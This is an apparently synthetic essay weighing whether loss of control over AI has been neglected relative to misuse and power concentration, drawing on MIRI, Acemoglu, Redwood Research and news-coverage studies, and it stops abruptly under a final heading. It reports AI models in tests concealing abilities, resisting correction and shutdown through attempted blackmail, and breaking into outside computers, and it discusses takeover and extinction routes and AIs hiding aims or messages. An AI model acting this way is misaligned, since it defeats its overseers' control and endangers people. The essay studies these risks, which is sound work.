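# Has loss of control been neglected in public discussion of AI risk?

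## Three accounts of AI catastrophe and the claim of neglect

In discussions of artificial intelligence, loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Journalists often call it rogue AI. The extreme case, in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity, is called AI takeover. The idea is about as old as the computer. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that less than a decade later another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

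Two other accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe compete with loss of control for attention. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The second is concentration of power, in which a person, company or government uses AI to gain or keep power that nobody else can check. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think loss of control is the main danger and that public discussion has played it down in favour of the other two. Some of their opponents think it has already had too much attention, while others think concentration of power is the risk almost nobody works on.

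### The three risks

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sorts the dangers by source into four categories. These are malicious use, in which people intend the harm; an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them; organisational risks, meaning accidents, leaks and thefts at the firms that build AI; and rogue AIs, the problem of controlling agents far more intelligent than their makers. The AI race and organisational risks are mostly conditions under which something else goes wrong, as when terrorists obtain a stolen model or developers lose control of a rushed one. The paper has no separate category for concentration of power, which it places under malicious use as "top-down" misuse by governments and companies, in contrast to "bottom-up"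 misuse by citizens.

The two are worth separating because their remedies conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that restricting powerful models to a few trusted parties makes terrorism harder but tyranny easier.

Their scenario for misuse begins when a biotechnology start-up's AI model, built to find cures for diseases, leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has tried for years to make a lethal virus but lacked the expertise. The leaked model does what the group asks, and with its help the group succeeds. The virus spreads for months and infects millions of people before anyone detects it.

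*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a few executives gain power without any AI system having to disobey its owners. An invented company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. AI then progresses very rapidly, with China close behind, and the US government puts all American AI development under a classified council on which Apex secures three of nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, forecast economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 a few executives steer every major decision, and hardly anyone can see it happening because their systems also filter the news and the government's briefings.

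For loss of control, one of the more detailed stories is the "production web" in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide AI risks by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Software that assists managers becomes good enough to replace them. Fully automated firms undercut firms that keep human staff, and come to trade mostly with one another. Each pursues some blend of profit, size and market share that its software learned by imitating human executives. For years goods get cheaper and life improves. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are at odds with human survival, the firms' facilities are too widespread and too secure for anyone to stop, and farmland, drinking water and even oxygen begin to run short. No one in the story means any harm. The difference from misuse resembles the difference between a nuclear bomb and a reactor meltdown, a comparison from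 the explainer *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*

Other versions are faster and centre on a single superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, a list of fears by the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein, treats the slow handover and the superintelligence with wrong aims as separate risks. Both fall under loss of control as defined above.

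The three risks overlap in places. A month after the release of the language model GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an autonomous agent, ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent was far too weak to succeed, but with a stronger one, the episode would have begun as misuse and ended as loss of control. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, treats rogue AI and concentration of power as analogous problems for governance. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the same developments that could let misaligned AI systems seize power could also let the humans in charge of AI systems do so. Counts of articles, laws or survey answers about each risk will therefore depend somewhat on how researchers classify such cases.

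"Existential risk" and "doom" are even worse guides, because they describe an outcome and not its cause. Hendrycks and colleagues define an existential risk as a catastrophe from which humanity would be unable to recover, which includes both extinction and permanent dystopia. An engineered plague might cause extinction, an AI-equipped tyranny might become permanent, and loss of control could lead to either, so a headline about extinction may be about a terrorist's virus. The best-known public statement on AI extinction risk is a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and signed by leading scientists and executives. It ranks the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war without specifying how AI would cause extinction. A few weeks later, *TASRA*, by Critch and Russell, insisted that even extinction risk has sources other than a single misaligned system. The Associated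 Press report that ABC7 carried in September 2026 also divides doomsday scenarios into those where a superintelligence controls people and those where a rogue state or criminal uses AI.

### The argument for loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, sets out the case at length in *The Problem*. The version below adds a step from Hendrycks and colleagues about competition.

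1. **Companies build capable agents.** An agent is an AI system that takes actions over time to bring about some result. Customers will pay for such systems, and MIRI argues that solving long, difficult problems is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish needs no feelings about winning in order to re-plan around every obstacle its opponent puts up.
2. **The agents' aims are not reliably the intended ones.** Developers do not write a modern system's aims into it. They run a training process that adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, and good behaviour in training is compatible with aims that nobody chose. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat, a sound guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. When a system pursues aims that its developers or users did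 not intend, researchers call it misaligned.
3. **Most aims are easier to achieve with power, and harder to achieve after a shutdown.** A system therefore needs no survival instinct to resist its operators. It is enough that it is good at removing obstacles, because a person with an off switch is one.
4. **Competition hastens deployment.** Companies and states that fear losing a race release systems before they understand them, and hand over decisions because those who keep humans in charge fall behind.
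5. **Correction fails.** Engineers usually make a technology safe by trial and error. But any change to an agent's aims is an obstacle to the aims it already has, so a sufficiently capable agent would tend to hide the fault or block the repair. Developers may get only one try with a system strong enough to do that.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Companies are plainly building agents and racing one another, but much of the evidence for unintended aims and resistance to correction comes from staged tests. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno describes tests in which models concealed their abilities, resisted correction and, in one simulated company, tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut the model down. Musheno adds that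 nobody has yet shown that a released model has a stable objective of undermining human control. Some evidence now comes from outside the laboratory. ABC7 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

Sohl-Dickstein doubts the argument for a different reason. He expects smarter systems to become less coherent, so that they would fail erratically instead of single-mindedly pursuing one wrong goal. The argument concludes only that people cannot correct the machines, and a further argument is needed to show that everyone would die. MIRI's research leaders are confident of that conclusion too, and put the chance of extinction at upward of 90 percent without an aggressive policy response soon.

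### The claim of neglect and its two rivals

In its strongest form, the claim of neglect is an accusation against people who accept that argument. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, charges in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that many of them are cowardly in public. He means, for example, someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but tells a politician that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons. Soares argues that such talk is useless at best, because it draws attention away from the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners sense that the modest measures on offer do not fit a fear of extinction. On this view, politicians have been reacting to a smaller problem than the one their advisers believe in, because the people best able to explain the chief danger, loss of control, have held back.

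People had a clear motive to hold back, because the claim that AI could cause human extinction spent years mostly outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme, according to Fortune (2026). It is harder to prove that they did hold back. Soares relies largely on private conversations, some of which he is not free to describe, and he was promoting a book on the subject when he wrote. But a similar accusation has since come from inside the industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private.

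Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks loss of control has had far too much attention. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has enriched a few leading AI companies and helped to concentrate power in them, because venture capitalists respond to each new warning by investing billions more. He does not think the people giving the warnings are lying, and he treats Coxon as a credible witness to what staff at these companies believe. But he thinks the belief is badly founded, especially the step from a hostile superintelligence to the death of every human being. His claim that the warnings increased investment is difficult to assess, because investment grew over the same years in which AI systems improved enormously, and it is not obvious how to separate the effect of the warnings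 from the effect of the products.

80,000 Hours makes the other rival claim, that concentration of power is the neglected risk. It says it knows of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on reducing the risk of AI-enabled concentration of power. Yet it ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem. 80,000 Hours and Soares could both be right, because its claim is about how many people work on a risk and his is about what people say in public.

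### Where, when and by what standard

Much of the disagreement comes from leaving out such details. Neglect can occur in the press, in government, among the public, or among the specialists who research AI risk or fund that research, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all four. Each also requires different evidence: article counts for the press, laws and official reports for government, opinion polls for the public, and papers, staff and grants for the specialists.

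Remarks by informed observers show how much answers to this question might differ. Musheno writes that policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse but less aware of misalignment, which "deserves more attention". Critch and Russell wrote in 2023 that most research papers on society-wide and existential risks from AI had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that loss-of-control risks have gained much prominence in public discussion. These remarks don't contradict each other, because the first concerns officials, the second researchers in 2023, and the third public debate in mid-2026. All three are introductory remarks in works about something else, so they deserve less weight than a count would.

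In September 2026, Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and set off a wave of further warnings. A survey or article count from before or after that month therefore cannot settle whether people neglected loss of control in the other period.

A risk's attention share is the fraction of AI risk discussion, in a given place and period, that is about that risk. The risk is neglected if its share is lower than it should be. People who argue about neglect use at least three standards for what the share should be, and they seldom say which.

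The simplest standard is that each risk should get an equal share of attention, which is a third if there are three risks. But that share depends on how the risks are grouped. Rogue AIs should get a quarter under the four groups used by Hendrycks and colleagues, and half under the Associated Press's two kinds of doomsday. The standard also treats the risks as equally serious, which hardly anyone in the dispute believes.

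A more defensible standard is that each risk's share of the discussion should match its share of the total danger from all three, where danger is roughly the probability of a risk multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, one reader might put the chance of catastrophe at 6 percent from loss of control, 3 percent from misuse and 1 percent from concentration of power, and regard the three outcomes as equally bad. Loss of control should then get 60 percent of the discussion. Another reader might swap the first and last figures and conclude that it should get 10 percent. If it actually gets 30 percent, the first reader will think it gets half the attention it should and the second will think it gets three times too much, even though they agree about how much coverage there is. In practice, people also disagree about severity. Sohl-Dickstein would also ask whether a risk, if it came about,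 would damage society's ability to deal with later ones.

Soares's accusation uses a different standard, which is whether people talk about loss of control in proportion to how much they believe it matters. An advocate who thinks 60 percent of the danger lies in loss of control, but gives it 20 percent of what he says in public, falls short by 40 points whether or not he is right about AI. Someone who talks mainly about bioweapons because they worry him more has neglected nothing by this standard. The standard is convenient because it can be applied without first settling how dangerous AI is, but it requires evidence of what people think in private. It also applies to fewer cases than the other two, because advocates, scientists and executives have beliefs to compare with their words, whereas a country's press as a whole does not.

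## Arguments about how much attention loss of control deserves

If attention to each risk should be proportional to its danger, people who think loss of control gets too much or too little attention have to argue about how likely it is or how bad it would be. Most of the arguments below are about one or the other. One less direct argument, common among people who fear AI takeover, links the probability of tyranny to the probability that humans lose control.

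### A tyrant has to keep control of the AI

Suppose a general or a chief executive plans to use AI to rule a country permanently. The plan works only while the AI obeys. If it stops obeying and nobody can correct it, the AI holds the power, and the would-be tyrant is as helpless as everyone else. Let entrenched tyranny mean a concentration of power so complete that nobody can remove the rulers. Then:

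P(entrenched tyranny) = P(tyranny given control is kept) × P(control is kept)

Two people may disagree about how likely a human tyranny is because they disagree about whether humans will keep control of AI. Both may think that whoever controls very powerful AI is fairly likely to abuse it. But the one who expects humans to lose control will think tyranny less likely, because a human could use AI to rule as a tyrant only if humans still controlled it.

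| | Pessimist about control | Optimist about control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people lose control | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Chance that people keep control | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Chance of tyranny, given control is kept | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance of entrenched tyranny | 0.12 | 0.147 |
| Loss of control as a share of the total | 62.5% | 12% |

The example leaves out misuse and treats the two outcomes as equally bad. If loss of control gets 30 percent of the discussion of these two risks, the pessimist will say it gets less than half the attention it should, and the optimist will say it gets two and a half times what it should. Someone who keeps the 0.15 but puts the chance of losing control at about 0.06 will think the balance is right.

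The condition that a tyrant must first keep control makes little difference here. It lowers the pessimist's figure for tyranny only from 0.15 to 0.12, and nearly all of the gap between the two columns comes from the tenfold disagreement about how likely people are to lose control. The condition greatly reduces the chance of tyranny only when loss of control is very likely. With a 0.90 chance of losing control, which is roughly the view of MIRI's research leaders, the chance of tyranny falls to 0.015, and loss of control makes up 98 percent of the total.

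The table also implies a drawback of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. If such research moved the world from the pessimist's column to the optimist's, tyranny would become more likely, because a tyrant needs an AI that reliably obeys. The total danger would still fall by almost half, from 0.32 to 0.167.

### Acemoglu's Corporation X

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, thinks the safety debate has focused on AI acting on its own when it should focus on people misusing AI. He made the case in a syndicated column, *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024). He assumes that AI systems will not act on their own until someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean a superintelligence that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. But a year before that, AI would already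 be extremely capable, and some group of people, which he calls Corporation X, would control it. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy and enslave people, it could do so, and the catastrophe that others expect from AGI would happen before AGI existed.

Acemoglu argues that Corporation X could do harm without being wicked, by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to function. Safeguards inside its models would not help, because the company could use its own technology however it liked. He thinks a rival Corporation Y would only make both companies more ruthless. He concludes that even perfectly aligned AI would not make people safe, and that stronger institutions are needed to restrain technology companies and the governments that control AI.

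Acemoglu is right that alignment is not enough, as the optimist's column shows. But that doesn't mean loss of control deserves less attention, because arriving sooner doesn't make a danger larger. Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in his Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He was responding to an earlier article in which Acemoglu listed the harms AI was already causing and then told readers to stop worrying about superintelligence. Alexander compared this to arguing that, because climate change already contributes to hurricanes, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

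The 2024 column is harder to dismiss because it supplies the missing premises, which are that AGI "seems highly unlikely" and that the systems before it will not be autonomous. Both premises now look weaker. In July 2026, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), Acemoglu said that models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024, although businesses had been slow to build useful applications on them. He added that AI agents had made the future much more uncertain. In August, he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that anyone who still thinks AI merely parrots text must have their "head in the sand", and he praised the way AI now produces mathematical proofs. He was not predicting AGI, but he no longer sounded as confident as he had in the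 column.

The premise about autonomy is weaker. Companies now sell agents, and some models under test have already broken into outside computers. Acemoglu allowed for this, writing that if systems start to act on their own before AGI, that day should count as T. But then AI in the year before T was nowhere near superintelligent, and no corporation could have used it to enslave anybody. The thought experiment works only if autonomy and overwhelming capability arrive together. In practice, autonomy has come first, in weaker systems. A company may have overwhelmingly capable AI under its complete control only briefly, or never.

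The worry about who owns the technology still applies even if AGI is near. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, shares Acemoglu's view that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic dangers, but assumes human-level AGI. Carvalho explores a scenario in which AGI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break, and calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

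Acemoglu has become less sure that AI will produce a Corporation X. When his interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, pointed out that cheap open-source models are close behind the leading ones, Acemoglu said he goes back and forth. He gave about a 30 percent chance, a number he admitted he was making up, that competition will leave the makers of the big models without much power. He still thinks the current approach to AI tends towards centralisation.

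### Extinction and the far future

The table treats tyranny and loss of control as equally bad, and many people would object to that. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives one reason to weight loss of control more heavily. Longtermists give great moral importance to the very distant future, but the effects of almost anything a person does to influence it seem to fade, often within years and almost always within centuries. Preventing extinction looks like an exception, because an extinct species stays extinct. Hutchinson calls such irreversible events lock-in.

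Hutchinson adds that a misaligned AI is more likely than a human tyrant to cause extinction, because tyrants generally have uses for other people, while an AI might have far-reaching aims that don't involve people.

The extra weight can reverse the conclusion about whether loss of control gets too much attention. If the optimist decides that loss of control would be five times as bad as tyranny, its share of the danger rises from 12 percent to about 40 percent. A 30 percent share of attention, which had been too large, is then too small.

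Hutchinson asks why many longtermists had moved towards worrying about concentration of power, and whether they had good reasons, rather than arguing for one side. One reason is that tyranny might also last forever. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, but advanced AI might let a dictator avoid death, perhaps by running a copy of their mind on a computer. Hutchinson takes this seriously but points out that new technology has also tended to destabilise whoever held power, and that AI would bring much new technology at once.

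In a comment on the essay, Ben Millwood goes further and questions whether extinction is special. Saving humanity this decade matters for the next trillion years only if the risk of extinction later falls to almost nothing, because otherwise extinction is only postponed. Those who expect the risk to fall usually imagine humans spreading through space until no single disaster could reach them all. Millwood argues that this dispersal might protect an ideology or a system of government just as well. This seems right, though someone could still think that a species is more durable than a regime if they had a reason why spreading through space would preserve people but not their institutions.

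The philosopher William MacAskill disputes a different step, from loss of control to extinction. In his reply to Hutchinson, he writes that in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, the human species survives, and that in nearly all of them AI still settles other stars. He therefore thinks AI safety is about who should guide the future, since there will almost certainly be one. He gives a less than 1 percent chance that some event before 2100 permanently stops Earth-originating life from reaching the stars, and a more than 50 percent chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of that future.

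MacAskill argues that humans could survive losing control to AI because keeping them alive would take few resources. By his estimate, present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the resources in the solar system, and the species could survive on a small fraction of that. A few AIs with a slight interest in human survival would be enough. They might be nostalgic, want to honour a promise, or want people around to study.

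Another commenter, Tristan Katz, asked whether "most worlds" meant the most likely worlds, since he finds the arguments that disempowerment would end in extinction quite compelling. MacAskill later estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the species survives beyond 2100 is more than 50 percent and perhaps 80 percent or higher. A third commenter, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill but expected that either less than 5 percent of people would die or more than 95 percent would.

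The most detailed estimates are in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which describes itself as low-effort and its subject as very speculative. Given a takeover by misaligned AI, it puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent and expects about half of all living people to die. The extinction figure comes from three sources:

- **Industrial expansion (about 15 percent).** AIs that build factories and power plants as fast as they can would eventually wreck the human habitat, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. A slight wish to keep people alive would therefore usually be enough, and the notes give an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have one. It might not be enough if rival AIs were racing one another and could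 not agree to slow down.
- **The takeover itself (about 5 percent).** Killing people may help an AI to win, or to hold on to power afterwards. The weaker the AI, the more it might need to kill.
- **A positive wish to kill or alter people (about 4 percent).** Training might leave an AI with strange preferences about humans, because humans figure so heavily in its training data.

These estimates depend mostly on the 85 percent figure. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it, and Redwood Research agrees. The dispute is about whether an AI that went wrong badly enough to seize power would be *completely* indifferent. One reader of the notes put the chance that it would care even a little at 10 to 15 percent at most. This reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about actual people, there would probably have been no takeover,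 and that a failed attempt would more likely produce a corrupted version of care, such as an AI that fills its computers with crude simulations of humans who praise it all day. On those odds, extinction is the most likely result of a takeover.

Nobody has evidence that could settle this, but it matters less than the heat of the dispute suggests. The survivors of a takeover would still have no say over their future, and Redwood Research itself doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does. What MacAskill's argument does weaken is the case for giving loss of control a large bonus for extinction. If only a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the fivefold weight applies to that quarter. Count the other three quarters as no worse than human tyranny, and loss of control is on average twice as bad, not five times. The optimist's 40 percent falls to 21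 percent, and 30 percent of the attention is once again too much. (MacAskill might go lower still, since he expects that in most such futures people would feel fairly content.)

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Other sceptics doubt that AI could exterminate humanity even if it tried. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a mid-2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, starts from how some species have driven others extinct. They have competed with them for the same resources, hunted them or made their environment uninhabitable. Intelligence was not the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

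Richards and colleagues then argue that AI could not follow any of these routes by itself. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories to do without people, and robotics advances much more slowly than software. It could use weapons of mass destruction only if governments first gave it control of them. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build. At each of these points, which the essay calls natural checkpoints, people would see the danger growing and could step in. As long as a superintelligence depended on humans, it would have reason to look after them, much as humans have reason to look after the plants that make their oxygen.

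The point about dependence still holds in late 2026, since AI cannot yet run a mine or a chip factory without people. It is a good reason to doubt that AI could exterminate humanity soon. The checkpoints are less reassuring, because they help only if somebody is willing to stop at them. In Critch and Russell's "production web", firms pass every checkpoint because any firm that stops to think loses business. The essay also only briefly discusses the possibility that an AI might persuade or trick people into doing its physical work. It proposes teaching people to resist manipulation, as companies already do with phishing emails. That may be sensible against present-day scams, but it is a weak defence against something much more intelligent than the people it targets.

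The essay's other main argument is that fear of extinction from AI resembles Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a minute probability of it outweighs every other concern. Richards and colleagues reply that societies do not set priorities this way and, for example, spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so unlikely.

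The Pascal's wager objection works against anyone who relies on a minute probability, but few people in this dispute do. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10 percent. People buy insurance against risks much smaller than 5 percent, and this isn't considered a Pascal's wager. Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction from AI alongside climate change and nuclear war, partly because they think doing so distracts people from the harms AI does now, but they do not want all research on extinction to stop.

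In the Scientific American article, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, describes a more systematic test. He and two colleagues tried to disprove their hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. Disease is more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but an AI could probably combine several pathogens to kill close to 100 percent. To kill everyone, it would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not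 be enough to cause extinction, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, but they could not rule it out. An AI could succeed only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, got people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after society collapsed.

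These findings concern a deliberate attempt to kill everybody, begun while humans still run the world. Loss of control does not require such an attempt. Conquerors seldom kill all the inhabitants of a country. They break its ability to resist, and can then take their time over what they do next. An AI that had already taken over would not need to hide its chemical plants from international inspectors. Vermeer's analysis therefore makes sudden extermination seem less likely but provides little evidence about the probability of takeover.

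The probability of losing control to AI needs its own argument. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes several senses in which humans could lose power to AI, and finds that the most radical kinds would require AI to become extremely powerful. Bales regards the case for expecting AI that powerful as speculative. Anyone who uses the most extreme outcome to justify giving loss of control a large share of attention should also accept that this outcome is less likely than milder ones.

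### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined whether academic papers on AI and existential risk support their claims. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, and got 233 results, of which 81 met their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, noting its definition of AI, its methods for arriving at probabilities and dates, and its assumptions about the surrounding world.

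Bareis and colleagues criticise many of the papers for assuming that dangerous AI will be conscious, sentient or self-aware, usually without explaining how it would become so. One predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Others attach precise numbers to events nobody knows how to predict, which the reviewers think makes guesswork look objective. Hardly any discuss the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. The reviewers conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to anything policymakers should prioritise.

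The complaint about consciousness is fair when applied to papers that rely on consciousness, but the argument for loss of control doesn't need it, as MIRI's comparison with a chess program shows. The complaint about numbers applies to the table at the start of this section as much as to anything in the 81 papers, and nobody should read the table as a forecast. But people who want *less* attention paid to loss of control also have to rely on probabilities. Bareis and colleagues recommend shifting attention to the here and now, which makes sense only if the more distant danger is fairly unlikely or fairly minor, but they don't say how likely or serious they think it is.

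The argument from material limits relies on the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI capabilities will run into obstacles because chips can't keep shrinking at the old rate and each new discovery takes more research effort than the last. These limits may yet stop AI short of superintelligence, but they had not visibly slowed progress by 2026, when even Acemoglu said that models had improved faster than he expected. Every paper in the review predates October 2024, so none could cover the past two years.

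The review also leaves out blogs, books and other unreviewed writing, which Bareis and colleagues say dominate the debate, because they hoped academic journals would have higher standards. They acknowledge that the databases also miss some critical scholarship. They mostly describe their findings in phrases such as "very widespread", without counts, so it's hard to tell how many of the 81 papers have each fault. The review is good evidence that a lot of published work on the subject is poorly argued, but a poorly argued claim can still be true, and the review gives no separate reason to think this one is false.

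### Where the categories run together

All of these arguments assume that people can distinguish loss of control from other AI risks. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that it makes sense to ask whether the tool or the user is at fault while AI is a tool, but that misusing an AI agent means telling it to do something harmful by itself. What follows looks much the same as if the AI had thought of the idea, and Ngo doubts that who thought of it is the most important thing about the threat.

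Ngo's technical argument is that defences against loss of control largely also defend against human misuse. A company needs much the same tools to monitor its AI for bad behaviour as to monitor its users. An AI that hides its real aims until the right moment resembles one in which a saboteur has planted a secret trigger, since in both a rare input sets off completely different behaviour. AIs that pass hidden messages to one another pose a problem like jailbreaking, in which a person finds words that make a model ignore its rules.

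Ngo thinks it is more useful for governments to ask how powerful the attacker is. People usually discuss AI-made bioweapons as a terrorist threat, and that threat is a reason to keep powerful models out of public hands. But armies have built some of the worst bioweapons, and an army will have advanced AI whatever the rules on publication. Open models might be useful for defence against an army. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is also a different problem from one installed throughout a major military. Ngo suggests speaking of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and thinks it usually isn't necessary to know which members are in charge.

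This argument is persuasive for people who build monitoring systems, but less so for anyone deciding which risk matters most, because once a coalition has won, it matters a great deal whether a human or an AI is in charge. Hutchinson's point that tyrants have uses for other people applies only to human tyrants. The remedies also differ. Alignment research could prevent an AI from leading the coalition, but, as Acemoglu argued, it would do nothing to stop a human leader whose AI faithfully carries out orders, and might even help that leader.

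Some cases don't fit neatly into any category. Bella, a commenter on Hutchinson's essay, suggests that a totalitarian ruler might hand control to an AI in order to stay in power. Dictators can never be sure that their generals and secret police are loyal, so they might want to replace them with AI systems that seem perfectly obedient. Each replacement would make the ruler more dependent on those systems. The ruler would also have silenced the courts, newspapers and rivals who might have noticed that something was wrong, so a misaligned AI would have very few people left to deceive. Bella argues that totalitarian control could in this way make an AI takeover more likely to succeed and bring it about sooner. *Keep The Future Human*, a pessimistic essay about where AI development is heading, also allows for such a handover when it predicts that people will "lose (or cede)" control.

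This case counts as loss of control because, in the equation, a tyrant appears only if people keep control. Yet concentration of power caused it. Suppose 0.05 of the pessimist's 0.20 chance of losing control comes through such a ruler. If that 0.05 is counted as concentration of power instead, loss of control falls from 62.5 percent of the danger to 47 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about what will happen. Such cases also make it harder to judge an advocate who fears AI takeover but talks in public about dictators. That person may be avoiding the subject, as Soares would suspect, or may be describing how they expect the takeover to begin.

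## What the news reports, before and after September 2026

Researchers can measure press attention by collecting articles and counting the risks they mention. Two large studies published in 2025 did this for January 2022 to October 2024, from before ChatGPT's release to almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Journalists in those years wrote much more about jobs, deepfakes, privacy and bias than about any kind of catastrophe. Loss of control got little coverage, but so did concentration of power and the use of AI to make weapons, which is evidence against the view that the press favoured those two risks at the expense of loss of control.

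### Sixteen thousand articles from 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched a database of world news for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "machine learning". They kept English-language articles from national news outlets and dropped outlets that a media-rating website lists as satirical, conspiratorial or otherwise questionable. They could not retrieve about three quarters of the remaining articles because of paywalls and dead links. The final set contained 42,853 articles, 43 percent of them American.

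The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described harms from AI and summarise each harm in a sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. For categories, they started with a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from government and company policies, and added existential risk, concentrated power and authoritarian uses of AI, which the list lacked. Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 1,060 summaries by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

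Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6 percent mentioned a societal risk, a category that includes job losses, deception and interference in elections. Another category, risks to legal rights, such as breaches of privacy or discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2 percent and harmful content in 8.3 percent. Existential risks came fifth of the six categories reported, at 7.24 percent, ahead of environmental risks at 1.9 percent. One article could count towards several categories.

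The 7.24 percent is a share of the articles that mention some harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of all 42,853 articles about AI. An article that mentions extinction in one sentence counts as much as one entirely about extinction, so the share of column space was probably even lower.

The instructions to GPT-4o, at least as the paper's appendix prints them, also contain an odd mistake. They define existential threats in nearly the same words as ethical risks, in terms of unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency. GPT-4o seems to have followed the label rather than the definition, because it found 95 percent of the cases that the human coders had marked as existential. But a quarter of the summaries it put in that category did not belong there. Correcting for both the missed cases and the wrong inclusions lowers the share of existential risks among all the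 harms summarised from 3.5 percent to a little under 3 percent, which is too small a difference to change the ranking much.

The figure was 9.0 percent in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 percent in North America and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent compared with 6.8 percent). Allaham and colleagues conclude that journalists cared more about harms already happening than about the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasise.

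### Misuse comes second, or first

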